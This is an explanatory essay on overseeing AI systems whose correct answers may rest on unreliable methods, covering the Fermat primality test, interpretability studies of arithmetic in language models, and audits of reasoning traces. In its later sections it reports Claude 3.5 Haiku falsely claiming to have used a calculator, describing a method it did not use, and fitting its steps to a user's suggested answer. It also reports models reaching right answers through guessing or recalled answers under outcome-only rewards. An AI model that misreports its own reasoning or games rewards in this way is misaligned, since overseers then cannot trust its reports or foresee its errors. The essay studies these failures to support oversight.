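# Overseeing AI systems that are usually right for unreliable reasons

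## Why a correct answer does not show that the method is sound

Overseeing an AI system largely means deciding which of its answers to use. The overseer is whoever or whatever makes that decision, such as a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, a court receiving a brief that a lawyer wrote with a chatbot, or a program that accepts or rejects code from another program. This is difficult because a system can be right most of the time by following rules that don't hold in general, and a correct answer does not show which rule produced it. A good record covers only the inputs the system has received so far, so it may be little help in predicting whether the system will handle the next one correctly.

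### Language models and chains of thought

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a training algorithm adjusts a model's vast number of connection strengths, or weights, whenever the model makes a mistake, so that it does better on the examples. Nobody writes the rules by hand, and whatever procedure the model learns is contained in its weights. Developers can measure how often this procedure gives the right answer, but they have no written description of it to check for correctness.

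A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought or trace, before its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026, dates the idea to 2022, when researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic if the user showed them worked examples or just asked them to "think step by step". From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers trained models to produce the steps unasked and use them as further input. The resulting models were much more capable. They reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that a trace need not be faithful to what happens inside the model,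 even though it reads like a record of how the model got its answer.

An algorithm, in the strict sense, is a procedure that gives the right output for every input it covers, as long multiplication does. A heuristic gives the right output for many of its inputs but not all, and its failure boundary separates the inputs on which it works from those on which it fails. Researchers who study the internals of language models have found heuristics in them, but nobody knows where the failure boundary is for most of these.

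### A test that fails at 341

The base-2 Fermat test is a heuristic for telling prime numbers from composite ones, and mathematicians have identified exactly where it fails. A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide; every other whole number above 1 is composite. Pierre de Fermat stated a theorem in 1640 which implies that if n is an odd prime, then 2^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. The test applies this in reverse. It takes an odd number n, computes the remainder, and returns "prime" if it is 1 and "composite" otherwise. For n = 7, 2^6 is 64, which is 9 × 7 + 1, so the test returns "prime". For n = 9, 2^8 is 256, which is 28 × 9 + 4, so it returns "composite".

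The theorem guarantees that every odd prime passes the test, but not that every odd composite fails. Someone who starts at 3 and works upwards will not notice this for some time, because the test correctly classifies all 169 odd numbers from 3 to 339, of which 67 are prime and 102 are composite. It then wrongly classifies 341, which is 11 × 31, as prime. Since 2^10 is 1,024, or 3 × 341 + 1, it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 341, and so does 2^340, which is the product of 34 copies of 2^10.

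The test returns "prime" for 170 numbers below 1,000. It is right about all 167 odd primes and wrong about 341, 561 (3 × 11 × 17) and 645 (3 × 5 × 43).

The 67 correct verdicts on primes below 341 are much weaker evidence than they seem. Fermat's theorem guarantees that these primes pass, and a rule that returns "prime" whatever the input would also score 67 out of 67. The 102 composites are better evidence, since any of them could have exposed a failure, but they all come from a range where the test makes no errors. Even a fairer sample, 102 odd composites drawn at random from those below 1,000, would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all three that the test wrongly calls prime.

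The overseer also cannot tell that a verdict is wrong by looking at it. The computation ends with remainder 1 and the word "prime" both for 337, which is prime, and for 341, which is not. Every step of the arithmetic on 341 is correct. The fault is in inferring primality from the remainder, which the test does in all 170 cases, although its verdict is wrong in only three.

Pomerance, Selfridge and Wagstaff (1980), in *The pseudoprimes to 25·10⁹*, found every odd composite up to 25 billion that passes the test. There are 21,853 of them among about 11.4 billion odd composites, and about one "prime" verdict in 50,000 is wrong. These exceptions are scattered among long stretches of correct verdicts, and infinitely many more lie above 25 billion. An overseer can make the test exact up to 25 billion by checking each number that passes against the list of exceptions, but no such list exists for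 a language model.

### The same trap with a language model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on several tasks, including identifying primes. The score on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many readers took this for a collapse in ability.

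The 500 numbers used to test whether GPT-4 could identify primes were all prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composites from the same range (1,000 to 20,000). Each was the product of two primes and had no factor below 30, so its last digit would not give the answer away. The March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so the default answer had changed. The written steps did not reveal this either. Asked about 19997, the March version correctly listed the odd primes up to 139 as possible divisors, stated that none of them divides 19997, and concluded that the number is prime. The conclusion is correct, but the trace contains no division. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the line between running the procedure and imitating it is blurred, but a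 remainder for each divisor would have counted as clear evidence of running it.

Chen and colleagues later added composites to their own test and reported 84% accuracy for the March version, which is hard to reconcile with a model that nearly always answers "prime". The choice of composites may explain some of the difference. In a set that includes even numbers and multiples of 5, a model can identify some composites from the last digit alone, which it can't do in the set with no small factors.

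Models have improved a great deal since. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, GPT-5 scored 96% on tasks about sequences of primes, which is a different task from judging single numbers. An average like this leaves open where the remaining errors lie, and the same results contain a case where that matters. On geometric sequences GPT-5 averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 48.99 points. Complete success on three variants in five and complete failure on the other two would produce exactly those figures. (The model's score for following instructions was also 60%, so the trouble may have been the format of its answers.)

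### What an overseer can do about 341

Suppose an overseer has to act on the Fermat test's verdicts and has no list of its failures. The simplest policy is to accept them all, which means accepting three wrong "prime" verdicts among the 170 that the test gives for numbers below 1,000. There are four other policies, and each has a counterpart for AI systems.

The overseer can have the system abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case on. Testing has covered the numbers below 341, so the system answers for those and abstains from 341 upwards. Between 341 and 999, this avoids three errors but loses 327 correct verdicts. A less wasteful rule would need a signal of which verdicts are doubtful, and the remainder provides none. The mathematics of selective answering covers how to set such rules when a signal exists.

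Another policy is tool delegation, in which the system hands the computation to ordinary software that does it exactly. For primality, the software can divide by each prime up to the square root of the number. The square root of 341 is a little over 18, so the software only has to try primes up to 17, and it finds that 341 is 11 times 31. One of the test environments in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives a language model functions for testing primality and for factorising, with questions that range from whether 17 is prime to the factorisation of 8191, which is itself prime. The arithmetic is then reliable, but the overseer still depends on the model to call the function when it needs to and to pass it the right number.

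The overseer can also demand a certificate, which is extra evidence that makes a particular answer easy to check. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that for complex tasks only programs that supply a certificate with every output are satisfactory. A factor certifies that 341 is composite, since anyone can multiply 11 by 31. Primes can be certified too, and one kind of certificate builds on the Fermat test itself. For 347, the next prime after 341, it uses the fact that 347 − 1 = 346 = 2 × 173. Dividing 346 by each of these prime factors gives 173 and 2, so the checker computes the remainders of 2^346, 2^173 and 2^2 on division by 347, which are 1, 346 and 4. Since only the first is 1, the powers of 2 run through 346 different remainders before they repeat. None of these shares a factor with 347, and only a prime n has n − 1 such remainders, so 347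 is prime. The same check fails for 341, because 340 = 2 × 2 × 5 × 17 and 2^170 already leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 341.

Last, a person can review the verdicts, and how well this works depends on which checks they use. Anyone will reject 645 because it ends in 5, and a reviewer who adds up the digits of 561 will find that it is divisible by 3. But 341 passes both checks, so a reviewer who stops there will approve it. A reviewer who knows the rule for 11 will catch it, because taking the digits with alternating signs gives 3 − 4 + 1 = 0, which shows that 341 is divisible by 11.

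### When the method matters

If the overseer can easily and completely check each answer, the method behind the answer does not matter. If 11 divides a number, it is a factor whether a coin toss or a theorem produced it. McConnell and colleagues point out that a certificate protects the user even when the algorithm is wrong, and that the user need not understand how the program found the certificate, only why it proves the answer. They also note that for many problems, nobody has yet found a suitable certificate.

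A similar idea lies behind the relaxed view of AI reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than how they do it. Mitchell gave the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which uses statistical associations that nobody understands. AlphaFold is a weaker case than the factor 11, though, because Mitchell accepts it on the basis of a track record: the associations "seem to work". But she wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them outside the fields where they can verify the results.

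Without a complete check, the overseer has to rely on the track record, which is poor evidence about rare errors. If one "prime" verdict in 50,000 is wrong, an auditor who rechecks 1,000 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding a mistake. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one mistake would do.

Using a test that can be wrong is sometimes tolerable. Engineers who generate encryption keys routinely use numbers that have passed tests of this family but have not been proved prime. Mathematicians have shown that for a random odd number below 10^100 and a random base in place of 2, the chance of drawing a composite that passes is below one in 36 million. This gives the engineers good grounds, because their software picks the numbers at random. The figure no longer applies if a stranger picks the numbers, because the stranger can send 341, a composite that passes with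 base 2, every time.

Language models work on inputs that other people choose, and no theorem bounds their error rate. Bengio and colleagues call it an out-of-distribution failure when a system breaks down on inputs or tasks unlike those in its training. They also warn that pre-release tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The model can also change, so an overseer who had learned in March 2023 that GPT-4 could be trusted on questions about prime numbers would have been badly misled by June.

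Researchers have gathered several kinds of evidence on how well each policy works for language models. Some examine the computations inside the models or audit the traces behind correct answers. Others have developed a mathematical theory of abstention and benchmarks to test it, run controlled trials of tools, and produced a growing number of machine-checked proofs. Evidence about the people who have to use the answers comes from experiments on human reviewers and from the records of courts, clinics and software teams.

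## What study of models' internals shows about how they compute

Unlike the Fermat test, a language model has no written rule to inspect. But anyone with a copy of its weights can change one part of its computation partway through a problem and see how that affects the answer. Researchers have done much of this work on simple arithmetic, where the right answers are known and the schoolbook methods are exact algorithms they can compare with the model's computation.

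### Finding the parts that produce an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some models treat 226 as one token and others as three. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a few dozen layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) updates each list separately using thousands of small units called neurons. A neuron's activation is how strongly it responds to an input. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities.

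Activation patching shows which components of a model affect an answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied it to problems such as "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. They first ran the model on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded its activations. Then they ran the subtraction, but replaced one component's output with its recorded output from the addition. If this made 158 less probable or 38 more probable, the component affected the answer. They repeated the swap for each component and averaged the effects over many problems.

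Ablation removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many problems. A circuit is a small set of components that does a task nearly as well as the whole model when researchers ablate everything else. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) notes that patching is still a common way to locate circuits. In probing, a weaker method, researchers train a simple classifier to read a quantity, such as the last digit of the answer, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

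### A heuristic with an exact boundary

People add long numbers from right to left, carrying as they go. A model that writes its answer one digit at a time starts at the left, so it must write the hundreds digit before the tens and units, where a carry may begin. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models account for carries using only the next column to the right.

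In the exact method, the carry out of a column is ⌊(t + c)/10⌋, where t is the sum of the column's digits, c is the carry into it, and the brackets mean rounding down. The one-digit lookahead rule uses t but ignores the columns that determine c. It uses only the smallest and largest possible values of c, which are 0 and ⌊9k/10⌋ when adding k numbers. For two numbers, the largest value is 1, so the rule computes ⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + 1)/10⌋. If the results agree, the rule uses that value as the carry. If they differ, it picks one at random.

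For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 4 + 9 = 13. Both ⌊13/10⌋ and ⌊14/10⌋ are 1, so the rule carries 1 and gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for the hundreds digit, which is correct because the sum is 440. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 4 + 5 = 9. Since ⌊9/10⌋ is 0 and ⌊10/10⌋ is 1, the rule picks 3 or 4 at random. The correct digit is 4, because 7 + 5 = 12 carries 1 into the tens column, which then carries 1 into the hundreds to give 402. The rule can't account for this carry because it ignores the units.

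With two numbers, the rule can fail only when the tens digits add up to exactly 9. Baeumel and colleagues tested this on Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about 7 billion weights each that write numbers digit by digit. They used five sets of 100 sums, which differ in where carries occur. The table shows the share of sums where each model got the hundreds digit right.

| Type of sum | Example | Carry under the rule | Mistral | Gemma |
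|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units that stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 0 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the units that passes through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | 0 or 1 | 77% | 81% |
| Carry that starts in the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 1 | 100% | 99% |
| No carry, but the tens digits add up to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 0 or 1 | 71% | 86% |

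The errors fall almost entirely where the rule predicts them, but the overall error rate fits less well than the paper suggests. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the hundreds digit right 97.4% of the time, but this treats the 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so the rule should be right 95% of the time. On 5,000 sums, Gemma scored 97.1%, or 98.0% when the prompt included a worked example, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. Three of these four scores are above 95% because the models are right on 71% to 86% of the difficult sums in the table, more than the 50% expected from guessing. Some information about the units column may be reaching the calculation of the hundreds digit. While the models were producing that digit, probes could read the units digit of the answer with up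 to 24% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing.

Unlike the Fermat test's failures, the model's failures here have an exact warning sign, which is that the two tens digits add up to 9. An overseer can check for this without running the model and send those additions to a calculator. The model would keep the other 90% of random three-digit additions, on which it hardly ever gets the hundreds digit wrong.

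Where the rule fails depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Meta's Llama3-8B writes a three-digit number as a single token, and it got every sum right in both of the difficult sets. But it writes six-digit numbers as two tokens, and its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds digits add up to 9 and a carry from the tens therefore causes a carry into the thousands. The rule is also ambiguous for a larger share of column sums when there are more numbers to add. With four numbers, the incoming carry can be as large as 3, and the rule is ambiguous for nine of the 37 possible column sums. Baeumel and colleagues put the rule's accuracy at 88% in this case. For random digits it would be 85%, because the ambiguous sums again include the most common ones. As more numbers are added, both models get worse as the rule predicts,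 but with eight or more numbers their accuracy is lower than predicted. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that such sums were rare in training.

### A bag of weak rules

Most of what researchers have found inside models is harder to summarise. Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit in Llama3-8B that accounts for 96% of the model's performance on the addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems it answers correctly. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer there. For each operator, about 3,200 neurons are enough, with about 200 in each of 16 layers, or roughly 1.5% of the neurons in those layers.

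Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division. On 226 − 68, the 150-to-180 neuron gives a small boost to 158 and about thirty other numbers. No single neuron picks out 158, but 158 receives the most boosts. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to a pattern of this kind, counting a match when at least 60% of the problems that most strongly activated a neuron fitted the pattern.

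The researchers used ablation to check that these patterns produce the model's answers. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems that fit the rule because other rules also supported the correct answer. In a second experiment, they switched off neurons from several of the rules that applied to each problem. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

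The study's analysis of errors is its most useful part for an overseer. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons' combined boost to the correct answer was slightly lower. The sample is small and the difference slight, so this is only a rough explanation. But it suggests that the model gets a problem wrong when thousands of small contributions add up to slightly too little, not because it has no rule for that input. An overseer could list missing rules, but this condition has no short description like "the tens digits add up to 9". To find out whether a given problem meets it, the overseer has to run the model and then work out the right answer by other means.

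The two studies are compatible. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that put several digits in one token, and they warn that models that handle digits one by one may work differently.

### Circles and a shared adding module

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found more order in the same kind of network. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* showed that models represent numbers partly through features that repeat at regular intervals, as the hours do on a clock. Features that repeat at long intervals give the rough size of the answer, and those that repeat at short intervals give remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even.

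Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent each number as a position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and along a straight line, which combine to form a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating around the circles. For example, on the circle with a period of 10, starting at 6 and moving 8 steps leads to 4, the last digit of 14. To test whether the models use this structure, they gave GPT-J, an older open model, a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activations for that number with activations for the right one. The correct answer's score rose by up to 8.34 with the real activations, by up to 7.21 with activations computed purely from the helix, and by only 3.09 with activations computed from a polynomial curve with as many terms.

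Rotation would always give the right sum if it were carried out exactly. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. By this standard the models still use a heuristic, because they carry out an exact method imprecisely. The helix does not show which sums they get wrong, and neither could the patching experiments, since Kantamneni and Tegmark included only problems that the model answered correctly. Nikankin and colleagues did the same when they located their circuit. This filter makes the mechanism easier to find, but as a result much of the evidence is about how models reach correct answers.

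*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is an exception because it traced some errors to a particular step. To answer a question such as which month comes six months after August, Llama3.1-8B turns August into 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 into February. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Most of the adding is done by 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%.

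The researchers then took questions about months that the model had answered incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, and transferred the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem. In 63% of these trials the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example), so it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month (June). An overseer who knew this would distrust the model's answers about dates but not its addition.

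*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the company behind this work, explains why several circles are useful. For 6 + 8, the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 give remainders of 0, 4 and 4. These remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and larger circles narrow the answer down to 14. The large circles are imprecise, so the small ones help to separate 14 from 13 and 15. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons for odd and even, the model's predictions on months drifted towards the neighbouring answers. Goodfire concedes that its account is incomplete. To steer the model from one answer to another, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, so other parts of the network probably contribute.

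Some of the disagreement between these accounts is about how to describe what a neuron does. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds whenever the result ends in 4 as one rule in a bag of rules, while Feucht and colleagues treat it as part of a circle with period 10. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that general mechanisms and shallow heuristics coexist in the same model, and that this affects how far to trust it. They consider it a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand what they do, because the answer depends on which mechanism handles a given task. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of how models do arithmetic as an open problem.

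### The same problem in another notation

Even if researchers understood a circuit completely, the overseer would still need to know whether it handles the same problem in different words. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models identical calculations as symbols, Python code and short word problems. They ranked the neurons that mattered in each format and found a small set common to all three. Removing these neurons quickly ruined performance in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect, which also suggests that the formats share machinery.

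The models use the same neurons across formats, but their accuracy varies with the format. Llama3-8B solved 75.4% of 2,520 multiplications written in symbols, 96.9% in Python and 65.3% as word problems. The smallest model, Llama3.2-1B, solved 21.0%, 73.3% and 48.2%. An overseer who tested the 8B model on code and then used it on word problems would have expected about 3 errors in 100 and got about 35.

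Naganna and colleagues could repair most of these failures. They took a calculation that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. They conclude that the formats differ in how they activate a common circuit. But the copied activations come from late layers, where the model has already largely computed its answer in the successful run, so the repair may partly consist of copying that answer. The method can't serve as a safeguard, because it requires a run that is already known to be correct.

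### A model's account of its own arithmetic

Asking a model how it reached an answer would be easier than studying its internals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's explanation with the computation itself. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, studied its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial product. Single neurons often serve several unrelated purposes, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret. They used the substitute to trace which features strengthen others on the way to an answer, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

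Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using what is in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the paths give 95. The feature for this last-digit sum is also active in quite different settings, such as when the model predicts the year of a journal citation from the volume number. When researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

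Asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The traced computation contains no such step. Nothing in training makes the model's explanations match its computation. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic through a separate process.

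The difference matters to an overseer because carrying is exact, while combining an estimate with a last digit works only if the estimate is close enough. An estimate of 92 gives the right answer, 95, because that is the closest number ending in 5, but an estimate of 89 would give 85. The model's explanation correctly describes a reliable method, so someone who believed it would see no reason to look for the point at which the model's answers start to go wrong.

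On a harder calculation, which depended on the cosine of 23,423, Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and think the model was guessing, though they cannot rule out some computation that their method misses. In another version, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Because the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, the model worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the reported steps changed to match it. For the square root of 0.64, by contrast, the model did take the square root of 64, as it wrote, and a wrong suggestion from the user did not change its final answer. These are single cases, and audits of written reasoning give a better idea of how often a model's stated steps differ from its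 actual computation.

### Larger models and longer work

The internals research covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Most of the models have between 1 and 8 billion weights, and some date from 2021. The problems are usually one operation on numbers below 1,000, often chosen so that the answer is a single token. Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead than one column. Feucht and colleagues say their findings may not apply beyond Llama3.1-8B. The Claude study covers a larger model, but its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

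Newer models can do much harder arithmetic without writing out intermediate steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked 13 of them for immediate answers to 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers. Accuracy ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%. A model's accuracy on one task was a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. On problems with five to seven nested operations, GPT-5.5 scored 99.8%, but Qwen3.5-397B scored 18.9%.

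Baherwani and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models. They accessed the models through outside providers whose settings they could not control, and Qwen3.5-397B scored only 90.6% on the multiplications when they ran it themselves. They also could not force GPT-5.5 and two other models to begin with the answer, which may have affected which responses counted. Still, a model that multiplies four-digit numbers almost perfectly in one go probably has better methods than the small models, and none of the circuit studies described here has examined such a model.

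Frontier models also usually write out their work, so they don't need the lookahead rule to anticipate carries. A model that adds column by column from the right has already written each carry by the time it needs it. Baherwani and colleagues observe that models still do much worse when they answer at once than when they use a chain of thought. But the network computes each written step, such as 6 + 9 + 1, by an internal method that nobody has verified. These steps are much smaller than the whole problem, so developers can test a far larger share of the possible cases.

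## Audits of written reasoning behind correct answers

A model's written reasoning can help an overseer in two ways. It may contain an argument for the answer, and if every step holds, the answer is right however the model found it. It may also be a record of the model's method, which would help predict how the model will do on the next problem. The argument can be sound when the record is inaccurate, and the reverse is also possible. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which is a sound argument for 95 but not the method it had used.

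Researchers have checked whether models' written reasoning is sound by looking for errors in reasoning that accompanies correct answers. They have also tested whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, by changing the reasoning or the question and observing how the answer responds.

### Six ways to be right by accident

A false positive solution has a correct final answer but an error in its written reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied such solutions from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They had trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded it whenever its final answer was correct. They took four of its solutions to each of 170 mathematics problems, most of them from competitions, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics looked for correct answers with unsound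 reasoning. They sorted the faults into six types, several of which can occur in a single solution.

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, but the solution turns out to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it always is | 21 |
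| Miracle steps | After some confused steps, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral to find its largest area, and the largest triangle happens to be equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these faults matter little, such as the missing check that x is not 0, which a reader can easily supply. Others are heuristics that work only in some cases, as one solution in the study shows. In this problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model undid the operations in the right order but counted each one as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer of (−7,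 −1) was still correct because any two rounds return a point to where it was. For this end point, the method works when the number of rounds is a multiple of 3 and fails otherwise. With seven rounds, it gives (7, −1) instead of the correct (7, 3).

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems on which the model had made a miracle step and 63% of those with other kinds of false positive. For comparison, 64 random guesses would include the right answer only about 6% of the time on one of the four problem sets, where answers range from 0 to 999. Mang and colleagues think the model memorised many answers from its training text and falls back on them when a derivation fails, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

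Rewarding only the final answer reinforces this habit. When Mang and colleagues instead rewarded the model according to a marking scheme for each problem, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 in a larger set of solutions. Harmless "outcome irrelevance" errors rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. Counting errors can be misleading because a model that shows more of its work has more chances to make visible mistakes.

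### How often stronger models do it

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025, all since superseded, on 32 questions. Annotators found false positives in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers picked questions on which every correct answer from their small model had been a false positive, so these rates are not typical. They note that o4-mini wrote very little, which made its solutions hard to judge.

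In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. They chose questions that need several steps of reasoning and have an exact answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were frontier models at the time, each wrote one solution per question in numbered steps, for a total of 237 traces.

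For each trace, the researchers recorded whether the final answer was correct and the first step, if any, that contained a false claim. A false claim counted even if the model later corrected it or never used it. Dropping an approach or leaving out a proof did not count, as long as the model stated nothing false. Physicists annotated 174 of the traces. Independently, Claude Opus 4.8 annotated all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged its labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing GPT-5.5's own annotations. The lead author then settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. In 79% of the traces that both had covered, the physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one only about half the time.

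The final answer was wrong in 83 traces and correct in 154. Of the correct ones, 130 had no error and 24 did, so about 16% were false positive solutions. But in 22 of the 24, the error did not undermine the argument for the answer:

- Eight errors were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or corrected. One model gave a matrix the wrong rank and calculated the right one several steps later.
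- Seven were in side remarks. One model misdescribed the phase of a wave when the question asked only for its amplitude.
- Seven were slips in calculation that did not affect the result. In one, the same wrong factor, equal to 1 or −1, appeared twice and cancelled out.

Only two traces lacked a valid argument. One question asked, among other things, whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many eigenvalues of a certain kind lie below 14. The model counted three, arguing that all of them except zero come in equal pairs. The two values it took to be equal are really about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was right, but it would have been wrong for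 any threshold between them.

Two out of 154 is encouraging, with some reservations. The annotators had the correct answers, which may have made them less likely to notice subtle errors in traces that reached those answers. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24. Gaps did not count as errors, so several of Mang and colleagues' types, such as a missing check that x is not 0, would often have passed.

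Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts, a broader category than errors. They count a correct answer as "solution hacking" if the model guessed, searched or recalled a formula where the question calls for a derivation. A panel of three AI models judged 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The panel classed 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers as hacks and about 21% of those from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The highest rate, 44.1%, was for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference.

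An overseer need not object to every shortcut. One question asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because the model searched for the primes instead of deriving them. But anyone can check the answer by multiplying the six primes, and a match proves it correct because a number has only one prime factorisation. Recalling a formula provides no such check, and formula guessing made up 66% of the hacks in physics.

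Ren and colleagues' rates for hard problems could be too high or too low. They call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that experts had identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of clean solutions. With those error rates, the panel undercounts hacks when they are as common as in the expert sample, where they made up over a third of solutions, but overcounts them wherever their true share is below about 30%. Its false alarms must be rarer on easy problems, where it flagged almost nothing.

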